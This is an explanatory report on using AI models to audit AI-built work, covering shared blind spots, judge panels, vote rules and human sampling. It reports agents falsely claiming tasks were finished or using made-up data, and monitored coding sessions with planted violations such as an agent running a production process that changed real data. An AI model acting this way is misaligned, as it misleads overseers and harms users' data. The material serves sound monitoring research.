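*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) starts from a real case in which Claude models audited 7,152 lines of instructions that Claude models had written for seven cooperating AI agents. The auditors found 51 inconsistencies over nine rounds, with corrections between rounds, and reported none in the last. Because the same model family wrote and checked the instructions, a shared blind spot could have hidden remaining inconsistencies.

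Calboreanu wrote a much smaller specification of four files and about 114 lines and planted five defects in it. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Grok 4.3 each checked it three times with the same checklist, without seeing the answers.

| Auditor | Average number of defects found, out of 5 | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.00 | Nothing |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.00 | Nothing |
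| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.67 | A mismatch between two files, in one run |
| Grok 4.3 | 4.00 | An outdated reference, in all three runs |

The outside models found largely what the Claude model had found, and Claude and Grok had no misses in common. Calboreanu calls this direct evidence against a shared blind spot in this specification, because the other models did not miss what Claude missed. The result counts against a blind spot common to all four developers' models, but it can't rule out one shared only by Claude models, since other developers' models would not have it.

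The test was also too easy to reveal much. Three of the four models found all five defects in at least two of their three runs, so an outside auditor had almost nothing left to add. The defects also belonged to categories that Calboreanu had derived from the 51 findings by Claude models, so any kind of defect that those models always overlooked would have been left out. Nobody has repeated the outside audit on the full 7,152 lines, where a shared blind spot would matter.

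One cause of misses in the larger audit had nothing to do with the auditor's developer. In the first two rounds, the auditor read one file at a time and found no mismatches between the agents' data formats. It found all five from the fourth round on, when it compared several files together. In one, an agent wrote a value called "priority_score" while the next agent expected "fix_priority". A model from another developer would also have missed this if it had read only one file at a time.

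Cross-auditing can also fail if developers' safety training is so similar that their models learn to overlook the same faults.

### Developers that test each other's models

In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and published the results that August. Anthropic switched off some external safeguards and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed worrying behaviour, especially in helping simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, meaning it agreed with users or flattered them too readily.

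OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In hallucination tests, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they gave fewer wrong answers than OpenAI's models but were less useful.

The published results mainly compare the models with one another. They do not separate new faults from those a developer's own tests had already found, so they can't show how many blind spots the exchange uncovered. Each company also brought its own scenarios, scoring rules and staff, any of which could reveal new faults even if both companies used the same model as the auditor.

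### The same model in a fresh session

If no suitable outside model is available, a new session with the same model may still help, because the auditor doesn't see the conversation that produced the work, including any mistaken claims that the work is complete. Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) used this approach in *Gym-Anything* to set up 200 software applications for testing AI agents. One Claude Opus agent installed and configured each application, then saved screenshots and logs as evidence. A second agent running the same model checked the evidence against a list of requirements, and could also run the software.

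The two agents differed only in their instructions. Aggarwal and colleagues report that the separate audits were more detailed and accurate than self-review. The first agent had sometimes used made-up data or left the software on a setup screen while claiming to have finished. Even an auditor with the same training can see a mistake like this in a screenshot.

Aggarwal and colleagues also had a separate model check whether Gemini 3 Flash had finished long computer tasks. The auditor saw the screenshots but not the agent's reasoning, because seeing the reasoning had biased its assessment. If a task was incomplete, the auditor explained what was missing and the agent continued. The share of tasks completed rose from 11.5% to 14.0%, about five more tasks out of 200.

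In Song's experiment, a fresh session alone did not significantly improve Opus 4.6's reviews. Its F1 was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the original conversation. Asking it to review the work again in the same conversation gave the lowest score of all ten methods, 21.7%, which was significantly lower than in a fresh session. Starting a new session takes almost no extra effort, so it is worth doing even if the benefit is small.

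*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) used a text adventure to test whether a model made honest claims about completing a quest. Separate sessions of Claude Fable 5 audited the analysis, which came from a model of the same family. The lead analyst had read only part of the data before claiming that the control games were free of a certain distortion, and one audit disproved that claim. Another audit reproduced all the main figures but found that a program for extracting numbers had missed some cases.

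A more complete reading or an independent calculation could expose these errors. Bronder cautions that auditors from the same family share assumptions and may overlook the same distortions, so GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, repeated two of the analyses. In one, it looked for particular kinds of language in the players' closing messages and marked 21 passages that Claude Fable 5 had not flagged. Nobody had yet confirmed whether these were real omissions. GLM-5.2 had also played the games, so it was auditing its own messages. An auditor from a different family than the analyst can still be closely related to the system under study.

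### Deterministic checks

Deterministic checks are most useful when a requirement has an exact answer. In CrossAudit, for example, the model must give a source for every number in a report by naming a file and quoting the relevant passage. A program then opens the file and checks that the passage is there and contains the same number, so the result does not depend on the model's judgment.

Dong tested these checks on 74 scientific reports without planted faults and 74 with one planted fault each. Every report came with the program that produced its results and with a log of the run. In 49 of the faulty cases, the report, results file and log disagreed, for instance because a number had the wrong sign. The checks caught all 49 and flagged none of the 74 reports without planted faults.

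Each of the other 25 faulty reports contained the same wrong number everywhere. The checks tested only whether the files agreed, so they caught none of these. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 23 of the 25 over four readings, usually after working out the result from the program. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags relied on incorrect calculations, so the auditor gave a sound reason for 21.

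The model auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 reports without planted faults. Eight of these flags turned out to be correct when checked individually. In most of the eight cases, the report named a file as the source of the program's inputs when the inputs were in the program itself. The other four flags were wrong, including one for a syntax error that didn't exist. Counting all 12 flags as false would have given a false-flag rate of 16% instead of about 5%.

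A more suitable deterministic check would also have caught most of the consistently wrong reports. Rerunning each program and comparing its output with the report exposed 70 of the 74 planted faults. In the other four, the values were so close to zero that the comparison counted the wrong number as equal to the right one. A model auditor is therefore most useful when rerunning the program is impossible or impractical, or when nobody has thought to do it.

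In a third study, Dong planted faults in 140 small tables of scientific data and left another 140 clean. A validation program used the written description of each table to check for impossible values, duplicate rows and similar problems.

| Check | Faulty tables flagged, out of 140 | Clean tables flagged, out of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation program | 92 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, four readings | 65 | 4 |
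| Both together | 112 | 4 |

The two checks often found different faults. The validation program did better on every kind of fault it had been written to catch. It flagged all 20 tables with duplicate rows, for example, while GPT-5.6 Terra flagged none. But GPT-5.6 Terra identified 18 cases of mixed units or swapped columns that the program had missed. One table listed an average atomic radius of 1.6 and a range of 135 picometres, and GPT-5.6 Terra flagged these values as incompatible. The planted fault had converted the average to a different unit.

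The program and the model missed the same 28 tables, close to the 26 expected if their misses were unrelated. Their error correlation was about 0.07, compared with 0.31 between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in Song's experiment. The two correlations come from different tasks and depend on which faults the researchers planted. In this case, though, the program worked differently from the model and had almost no general tendency to miss the same faults.

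However, both checks missed all 20 tables in which Dong had shuffled some of the values in the column to be predicted, so that they no longer matched the rest of the row. These tables account for most of the 28 joint misses. Each shuffled value was plausible by itself, so detecting the error would require comparing relationships across many rows, which the validation program did not attempt and GPT-5.6 Terra did not manage.

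Deterministic checks can also repeat the mistakes of the person or model that wrote them. Dong's validation program left out one range given in the documentation for the concrete data, and would have flagged another faulty table had it included that range. When models write the checks, the checks can agree with each other and still be wrong. In another of Dong's studies, a model generated tests for Python programs, and a filter kept a failure only if most further attempts at test generation confirmed it. Wrong tests still caused 12.2% of the remaining failures.

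Some requirements have no exact test. In the case Calboreanu describes, simple text searches confirmed that corrections had been made but missed passages that contradicted one another in meaning. A program could compare the field names two agents use, but it would have more trouble deciding whether an explanation is misleading.

### Deciding which auditor and checks to use

Capability should come first when choosing an auditor, because an outside model that finds few faults adds little, however different it is from the audited system. Candidates should take the same test on planted faults, with the same files, instructions and number of readings. Their thresholds should be set to produce similar false-flag rates, since otherwise the test may favor whichever model reports more. Improving the instructions is also worth trying before replacing a model, because one sentence doubled the recall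 of GPT-5.6 Terra.

Among similarly capable auditors, the next thing to compare is how much their misses differ from those of the audited system. Coming from a different developer suggests that an auditor's misses will differ but doesn't guarantee it. CAPA can help screen candidates, but a more informative test is to take faults that the audited system or the current auditor missed and count how many each candidate finds. In Song's main comparison, Opus 4.6 missed 94 errors. GPT-5.4 found 29 of them, and a second round by Opus 4.6 found 8. If a stronger model from the same developer finds as many of the missed faults as an outside model, there is little reason to prefer the outside model for that task.

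Any model chosen as the auditor should work in a fresh session. It needs the work, the specification and direct evidence such as logs or screenshots, but not the author's reasoning or claims of success. It should also be able to read related files together, since some faults are mismatches between files.

Deterministic checks should settle every question that code can answer, and should run before the model auditor starts. In CrossAudit, a failed check blocks the work even if the model finds nothing wrong. A passed check confirms only what the program tested. A report may still be wrong even if all its numbers match their sources, so the audit should also rerun the calculation where possible.

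## How many auditors to use and how to combine their verdicts

An audit can use several auditor models instead of one, but each addition contributes less when the auditors tend to miss the same faults. The effective number of auditors measures this loss:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

*n* is the number of auditors and *r* is the average error correlation between pairs of them. The formula comes from survey sampling. The derivation scores each auditor 1 for a fault it misses and 0 for a fault it finds, then averages the scores over the panel. If every auditor misses the same share *p* of the faults, this average has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*. For *m* independent auditors, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of auditors.

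The effective number is *n* when there is no correlation. With any positive correlation *r*, it approaches 1 ÷ *r* as the panel grows, so at a correlation of 0.5, no panel is equivalent to more than two independent auditors.

### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a single-author preprint, applied the formula to nine models from seven families: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the label that most of 100 people had chosen. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the effective number was 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18.

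Ghanem and Al-Bander derived their correlation of 0.44 from this panel. Their value is slightly higher because they started from the rounded figure of two votes.

Kohli also calculated the effective number for every smaller panel that the nine judges could form:

| Judges | Average effective number |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 1.96 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| Unlimited, at the same correlation | 2.56 |

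Lowering the correlation between judges would help more than adding judges. Eighteen judges with a correlation of 0.391 would be equivalent to only 2.35 independent judges, while nine with a correlation of 0.20 would be equivalent to about 3.5.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, and when all nine gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair, and their unanimous labels would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

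A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Leaving out one judge raised the panel's accuracy in six of the nine cases, with the largest gain, 1.3 points, coming from leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, identifying the best judge requires a set of correct answers, which someone who needs a panel may not have.

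Some of the shared errors are open to dispute. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and for 22 of them, fewer than half the people agreed on any label. But ambiguity can't explain all of these errors, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

These judges labelled text and did not audit systems, and Kohli cautions that the correlation may differ in tasks such as code review. The models are also no longer the newest, but Hossain and colleagues report a correlation of 0.56 between newer judges, which suggests that the problem has not gone away.

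### Whether some faults escape every auditor

The effective number describes how much the panel's average varies. It does not show how many faults every auditor would miss, because that depends on why their misses coincide.

The common-cause, or common-mode, model that Ghanem and Al-Bander take from reliability engineering extends to any number of auditors. If a fault defeats every auditor of one lineage with probability *g*, and each auditor otherwise misses it independently with probability *q*, the share of faults that escape *k* auditors is

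*g* + (1 − *g*) × *q*^*k*

Adding auditors soon makes the second term negligible but does not change the first, so the escape rate levels off at *g*. For auditors that each miss 10% of faults and have an error correlation of 0.44, *g* is 4.6%, nearly half of each auditor's misses. By comparison, safety engineers usually estimate that 0.5% to 5% of failures in diverse programmable electronics have a common cause.

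Ghanem and Al-Bander report an objection from Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations and sent them an unpublished comment. Toeda argued that differences in how hard faults are to detect, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, could produce the same pairwise correlation without any group of faults that every auditor misses. Toeda's alternative model draws each fault's probability of being missed from a smooth distribution. It matches the common-cause model's average miss rate and joint miss rate for two auditors, but its escape rate keeps falling as auditors are added.

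| Auditors | Faults out of 1,000 that escape all, if misses are independent | Common-cause model | Difficulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 49 | 49 |
| 3 | 1 | 47 | 32 |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 | 46 | 18 |
| 9 | Fewer than 1 | 46 | 9 |

With nine auditors, 4.64% of faults escape in the common-cause model and 0.94% in the difficulty model. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the objection and now describe 4.6% as the highest level at which the escape rate could settle, given these pairwise figures. They still think that some faults, such as a hidden instruction that works on every model in a family, probably escape every auditor in a lineage.

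To tell the models apart, a tester needs at least three auditors and a set of faults whose presence is known independently of the audited system, such as planted faults. The tester then counts the faults that every auditor misses. Three auditors might be enough to distinguish 47 missed faults from 32, but not to detect a small group of faults that no auditor can find. If 1% of faults were impossible for any auditor to find and the rest varied in difficulty, three auditors would all miss 33, almost the same as the 32 in the difficulty model. Nine auditors would all miss about 15, compared with about 9 in the difficulty model.

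Kohli's results allow a rough test of the two models, because they include how many items all nine judges got wrong and how many all nine got right. Given the judges' average error rate and correlation, the common-cause model predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 158 items and right on about 116. The difficulty model predicts about 47 and 288. The actual numbers were 51 and 290, close to the difficulty model's predictions.

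This calculation assumes the judges are equally accurate, and it covers a panel from seven families, not auditors of a single lineage. It also can't rule out a small group of items that every judge would get wrong. But it is a reason to doubt that a mixed panel stops improving after three or four auditors. "Difficulty" here means difficulty for these models. Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them, but that grouping explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

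In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, one auditor from a different family can catch more faults than any number of auditors from the audited system's own family. They assume a common-cause share of 90% within a family and 46% across developers. Under those assumptions, 9.0% of faults escape both the audited system and an unlimited panel from its family, but only 4.9% escape both the audited system and one auditor from another developer. The 90% may be much too high for models that share only a developer. In Kohli's main test, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of judges from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families.

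### Any flag, a majority or unanimity

A panel also needs a rule for combining its verdicts into one. Suppose three auditors examine 100 faulty items and 900 sound ones, and each auditor flags 70% of the faulty items and 10% of the sound ones. The table compares independent auditors with auditors whose misses have a correlation of 0.4 and whose false flags have the same correlation. The figures for the correlated auditors rely on the assumption that items vary smoothly in difficulty.

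| Rule | Faults found, independent auditors | False flags, independent auditors | Faults found, correlated auditors | False flags, correlated auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor alone | 70 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| Any flag counts | 97 | 244 | 88 | 171 |
| Majority vote | 78 | 25 | 72 | 73 |
| All three must agree | 34 | 1 | 50 | 25 |

A majority vote of independent auditors finds more faults than one auditor and raises far fewer false flags. If the auditors' errors are correlated, most of this advantage disappears, and the majority finds only two more faults than one auditor and raises 17 fewer false flags. Accepting a flag from any auditor still finds 18 more faults than one auditor, but also raises 81 more false flags. If a person needs 15 minutes to dismiss each false flag, that is about 20 hours of extra work, which may be worthwhile for security vulnerabilities but not for minor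 errors in documentation.

Song points out that two imperfect auditors always find more faults together than either does alone, unless they find exactly the same ones, so the gain has to be large enough to justify the false flags.

People who use models to select research papers for a literature review face the same choice. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) combined pairs of screening runs and kept every paper that either run had selected. Two runs of GPT-5.4 found 276 of the 316 relevant papers and kept 548 papers overall. One run of GPT-5.4 and one of Gemini 3 found 295 relevant papers but kept 820 overall. Replacing the second GPT-5.4 run with Gemini 3 added 19 relevant papers and 253 irrelevant ones.

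With a larger panel, testers can adjust the number of votes needed for a flag. *SciLitBench* (2026), another study of paper selection, found that low thresholds kept nearly every paper and high ones excluded too many. Giving up two percentage points of recall raised precision, the share of selected papers that were relevant, from 27.5% to 41.1%. The right threshold for an audit depends on how harmful a missed fault would be compared with a false flag, and testers should choose it by trying the panel on planted faults before the real audit.

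Majority voting works best when the models make different mistakes. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), three models voted on whether online content broke a platform's rules. In one policy area, the vote had the same false-flag rate as the model with the lowest, and it found more violations than either of the two models with low false-flag rates. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports high agreement between models but low accuracy, so a vote would correct few of their errors.

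A majority vote is a poor defence against a shared blind spot. If two auditors from the audited system's family miss a fault and one from a different family finds it, the correct finding is outvoted. A flag from the only auditor outside the family is therefore worth checking separately, even when the others disagree.

### Weighting the votes

One way to improve on a simple vote is to give accurate auditors more weight. If an auditor's verdicts are right with probability *a*, and its errors are independent of the others', the best weight is

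log(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*))

With these weights, an auditor that is right 90% of the time outweighs five auditors that are each right 60% of the time. An auditor that is right half the time has a weight of zero. One that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its vote counts as evidence for the opposite verdict.

For audits, it is better to weight flags and clean reports separately. The auditors in the example above flag 70% of faulty items and 10% of sound ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of a fault by 7 and a clean report divides them by 3. If one item in ten is faulty, the odds start at 1 to 9. Two flags and one clean report multiply them by 7 × 7 ÷ 3, or about 16, which brings the probability of a fault to about 64%.

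This calculation is wrong if the two flags come from auditors that always agree. The second flag then adds no evidence, and the true probability is only about 21%. Weighting the auditors by accuracy does not prevent this error, because both may be equally accurate.

Kohli tested on four datasets whether weighting the verdicts better could recover some of the accuracy lost to correlation. MNLI and SNLI consist of sentence pairs. In AlphaNLI, the task is to choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench it is to choose the better of two responses.

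| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted to reduce correlated errors | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

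The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without knowing the correct answers. This makes it attractive for audits, but it can overestimate the accuracy of related judges because they agree. The methods that ignored correlation closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weights that accounted for correlation improved accuracy on three datasets but reduced it on AlphaNLI.

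Weak judges can be worth keeping because their disagreement often marks an uncertain case. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) combined the votes of between 38 and 174 judges on each of four datasets, then used items with known answers to correct the resulting probabilities. The corrected probabilities were better with all the judges than with only the five most accurate. On one dataset, the average log loss, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability, was 0.006 with all the judges and 0.013 with the top five.

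Li's result is compatible with Kohli's because Kohli counted correct verdicts, while Li measured how well the stated confidence matched the results. Without the correction, removing weak judges sometimes made verdicts more accurate. Keeping them helped least when the judges were redundant. The two losses are equivalent to assigning probabilities of 99.4% and 98.7% to the right answer, so the practical difference may be small.

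### Rules that allow for dependence

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model the connections between judges directly. An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, gives each judge its own tendency to flag an item and each pair of judges a tendency to agree or disagree. If the tendencies to agree are the same for faulty and sound items, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but its weights allow for redundant judges. If they differ, the rule also has to consider pairs of votes:

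log-odds of a fault = constant + Σ *a*ⱼ × voteⱼ + Σ *b*ⱼₖ × voteⱼ × voteₖ

An auditor's vote is 1 if it flags the item and 0 if it reports the item clean. The weight *a*ⱼ applies when auditor *j* flags the item, and *b*ⱼₖ applies when auditors *j* and *k* both flag it. If the two often raise the same false alarms but seldom find the same real faults, *b*ⱼₖ is negative and their joint flag counts for less.

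Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring dependence between judges can reduce accuracy even with unlimited judges. In their simplest case, an extreme one chosen for the proof, every judge flags half of the faulty items and half of the sound ones, so no single vote carries any information. But the judges tend to vote alike on faulty items and not on sound ones. A rule that assumes independence can do no better than always guessing the more common answer, while a rule that uses how strongly the judges agree becomes almost perfect as the number of judges grows. With six recent models judging relevance, toxicity and summaries, their method, which accounts for dependence, also performed better than majority voting and Dawid–Skene.

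Rules that account for how auditors agree with one another need much more data than a simple vote does. Nine auditors form 36 pairs, and each pair may agree at one rate on faulty items and at another on sound items, which makes 72 rates to estimate. An auditing team with 50 planted faults cannot estimate them reliably. A simple precaution is to group closely related auditors and give each group one vote.

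Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show in *RoPoLL* that one faulty judge can distort an ordinary average of scores by any amount, and they propose a robust average that still works when up to half the judges are faulty. This protects against malfunctioning judges, but not against a blind spot shared by most of the panel. If only one auditor notices a serious fault, its score is the outlier, and a robust average may give it little influence.

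### Panels from one developer or several

*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses a task closer to an audit than Kohli's labelling tasks. Apollo had 16 models read 2,904 records of AI coding sessions. A model had inserted a failure into each session, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion. Apollo told the 16 judges which type of failure to look for, and they scored its severity from 1 to 10.

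Averaging the scores of different models gave better results than running one model several times. Repeated runs don't correct a model's tendency to score too high or too low, while different models' tendencies can partly offset each other. The best panels of two and three models all combined developers:

| Panel with the best ranking | Rank correlation with the reference scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 |
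| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.92 |

Models from one developer often made similar judgements. Apollo Research compared each model's scores with the reference scores and found that the differences correlated at up to 0.78 between Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Claude models often recognised a violation but treated it as minor if the work seemed local or internal. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production process, which changed real data. The reference score was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the session a 2, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 gave it a 5, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave it a 7.

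The same session shows a weakness of averaging. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the session a 6, so the average for the best panel of three is also 6. If a score of 7 triggered a human review, the average would miss the failure, but a rule that triggered review when any one auditor flagged the session would catch it.

Gemini models showed no comparable similarity to one another. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that errors were no more correlated among three Gemini models than between judges from different developers. In Kohli's main test, the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93.

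Apollo Research's comparison may be biased towards mixed panels. Its reference scores came from a process that used several models, so an average over several models may resemble the reference without being more accurate. However, the process was given the failure in each session, and its scores matched the researchers' judgement in 99 of the 100 cases they checked. The researchers also chose the best panels on the same data they used to evaluate them, so the gains are probably somewhat exaggerated.

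Even so, the gains from a second and third strong model were small. The panel of three cost $0.89 per session, compared with $0.42 for Opus 4.8 alone. Apollo Research also recommends a pair of cheap models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, at $0.044 per session, and reports that two cheap models often do better than one expensive model. These results and Kohli's figures suggest starting with two or three auditors from different developers, and adding another only if it finds planted faults that they miss.

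### Keeping earlier verdicts from later auditors

Auditors that read each other's conclusions can become correlated even if they have nothing else in common. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026), a single-author preprint, studied this in a simulated supply chain. Six AI agents handled steps such as manufacture, inspection and freight, and each filed a report. Arslan introduced a defect at one of the first five steps, and an auditor model from a different developer tried to identify which one.

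If an agent noticed a problem, its report included a line naming the step it suspected. Arslan ran the audit with and without this line, changing nothing else. The table shows how often the auditor found the right step when the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

| What the auditor read | An agent had named the right step | No agent had named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with the suspected step | 70.5% | 4.1% |
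| Reports without the suspected step | 55.7% | 45.2% |
| The original documents | 76.7% | 60.3% |

When the agents were wrong, the auditor almost always repeated one of their suggestions and did much worse than the 20% expected from guessing randomly among the five steps. Removing the line that stated the conclusion from each report raised the auditor's accuracy by 41 percentage points. The reports' other observations were often enough to find the defect, but the auditor had followed the conclusion instead.

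Stronger auditors had the same problem. When they could see the suspected step and it was wrong, GPT-5 succeeded in 5.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 13.5%. When they couldn't see it, GPT-5 succeeded in 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 52.5%. The effect also appeared when the agents were Claude Haiku 4.5, and it was larger in a second simulation, which was about software delivery.

When the agents were right, hiding the line lowered accuracy by 14.7 points in the main simulation. By these figures, hiding earlier conclusions helps if they are wrong more than about a quarter of the time. In the software simulation, Arslan found no clear drop in accuracy from hiding the line when the agents were right. The comparison was exploratory, and the results did not support Arslan's original hypothesis about how shared responsibility affects the reporting of problems. But the main result held when Arslan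 repeated the comparison with the two versions mixed together in a single run.

Arslan also tested the auditor on cases without defects. It made no accusations in 7,996 cases where every agent had stayed silent. When an agent had raised a false alarm, however, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of cases when the agents were GPT-4.1 mini and 62.6% when they were Claude Haiku 4.5.

The experiment concerned the source of a defect, so it does not show whether an earlier report of "no faults found" would make an auditor overlook one. That risk is plausible, though, and guarding against it takes little effort. Each auditor should record its findings before seeing anyone else's, and a program should then combine them. If a later auditor has to check a particular finding, it should receive the evidence without the earlier auditor's conclusion. Otherwise, the panel may count one auditor's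 opinion several times.

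## Having people check a sample of the results

When every auditor on a panel misses a fault, they all pass the item. People who review only flagged or disputed items will therefore never find the auditors' shared blind spots. Those reviews still help by removing false flags and settling disagreements, but people also need to check some of the items that every auditor passed.

### Choosing which clean verdicts to check

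The tester should sample at random from the items marked clean, since otherwise they can't reliably estimate how many faults remain among the items nobody checked. The sample can favour items where a missed fault would do more harm, such as code that handles payments, as long as every item has a known chance of selection. The tester then weights each checked item by the number of items it represents when estimating the total number of faults.

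Suppose the auditors all pass 10,000 items, of which 1,000 are high-risk. People check 200 of the high-risk items and find 4 faults, then check 200 of the other 9,000 and find 1. Each high-risk item in the sample represents 5 items and each of the others represents 45, so the estimated number of faults is 4 × 5 + 1 × 45 = 65. Without these weights of 5 and 45, scaling up from 5 faults in 400 items would give an estimate of 125. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses similar weights where an algorithm decides, as results come in, which comparisons people should judge.

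The tester can also make better use of reviewers' time by sampling more of the items on which the auditor is unsure. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for such estimates, includes this method. This works if the auditor tends to be unsure when it is wrong. But auditors with a shared blind spot may be confident and wrong, so the tester should also give items they confidently judge clean a minimum chance of being selected.

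### What it means to find no faults

If a share *f* of the clean items is faulty and reviewers notice every fault, a random sample of *n* items contains no faults with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the fault rate:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3 ÷ *n*

A tester who finds no faults in a sample of 300 items still cannot rule out a fault rate of about 1%, or 100 faults in 10,000 items. If reviewers notice only some of the faults, the tester must divide that 1% by their recall, the share of faults they notice. The tester can measure recall by mixing planted faults into the sample.

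| Clean items checked without finding a fault | Upper limit if reviewers notice every fault | Upper limit if reviewers notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 300 in 10,000 | 6%, or 600 in 10,000 |
| 300 | 1%, or 100 in 10,000 | 2%, or 200 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 30 in 10,000 | 0.6%, or 60 in 10,000 |

If reviewers find one fault in 300 items, the best estimate is about 33 faults in 10,000, and the upper limit rises to about 157. The tester can also work out why every auditor missed the fault and search the remaining items for others like it.

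Random sampling is poor at finding rare faults. If 10 of 10,000 items marked clean are faulty, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 2,600 items. This is the main reason to sample more heavily where a single missed fault could be serious.

### Correcting the auditor's count of faults

People's labels can also correct an auditor's count of faults across all items, including those no person checked. Without any labels, people can't tell whether an auditor that flags 8% of items has found every fault or only half the faults in a set where 16% of items are faulty. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that for right-or-wrong verdicts, neither more judges nor unlimited data can generally recover the true fault rate without correct labels.

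One correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from epidemiology, where it estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed using it for model judges. An auditor's flags are a mixture of real and false ones:

share flagged = recall × true fault rate + false-flag rate × (1 − true fault rate)

Solving for the true fault rate gives

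true fault rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (recall − false-flag rate)

The sample must include clean verdicts, because reviewers who label only flagged items will always measure a recall of 100%.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need separate estimates of recall and the false-flag rate. It takes the share of items that the auditor flagged and adds the auditor's average error in the sample:

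true fault rate ≈ share flagged in the full set + (share faulty in the sample − share flagged in the sample)

Suppose an AI auditor flags 8% of 10,000 items, and people label another 500 drawn at random from the same source. The auditor flags 45 of the 500, and people confirm 30 of these flags. They also find 20 faulty items among the 455 that the auditor passed. In total, 50 items, or 10% of the sample, are faulty, while the auditor flagged 9%. The corrected estimate of the share of faulty items is 8% + (10% − 9%) = 9%.

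| Method | Estimated share of faulty items | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's flags, uncorrected | 8.0% | Unknown, because the error is systematic |
| People's labels alone | 10.0% | ±2.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.2% | ±3.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.0% | ±2.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 9.4% | ±2.1 points |

The tuned version, called PPI++, gives the auditor's flags less weight when they match people's labels poorly. In this example the best weight is about 0.59, so the estimate is 10% + 0.59 × (8% − 9%), or 9.4%. Reaching the same precision without the auditor would take about 750 human labels, so the auditor's verdicts have saved about 250, and an auditor with better recall would save more.

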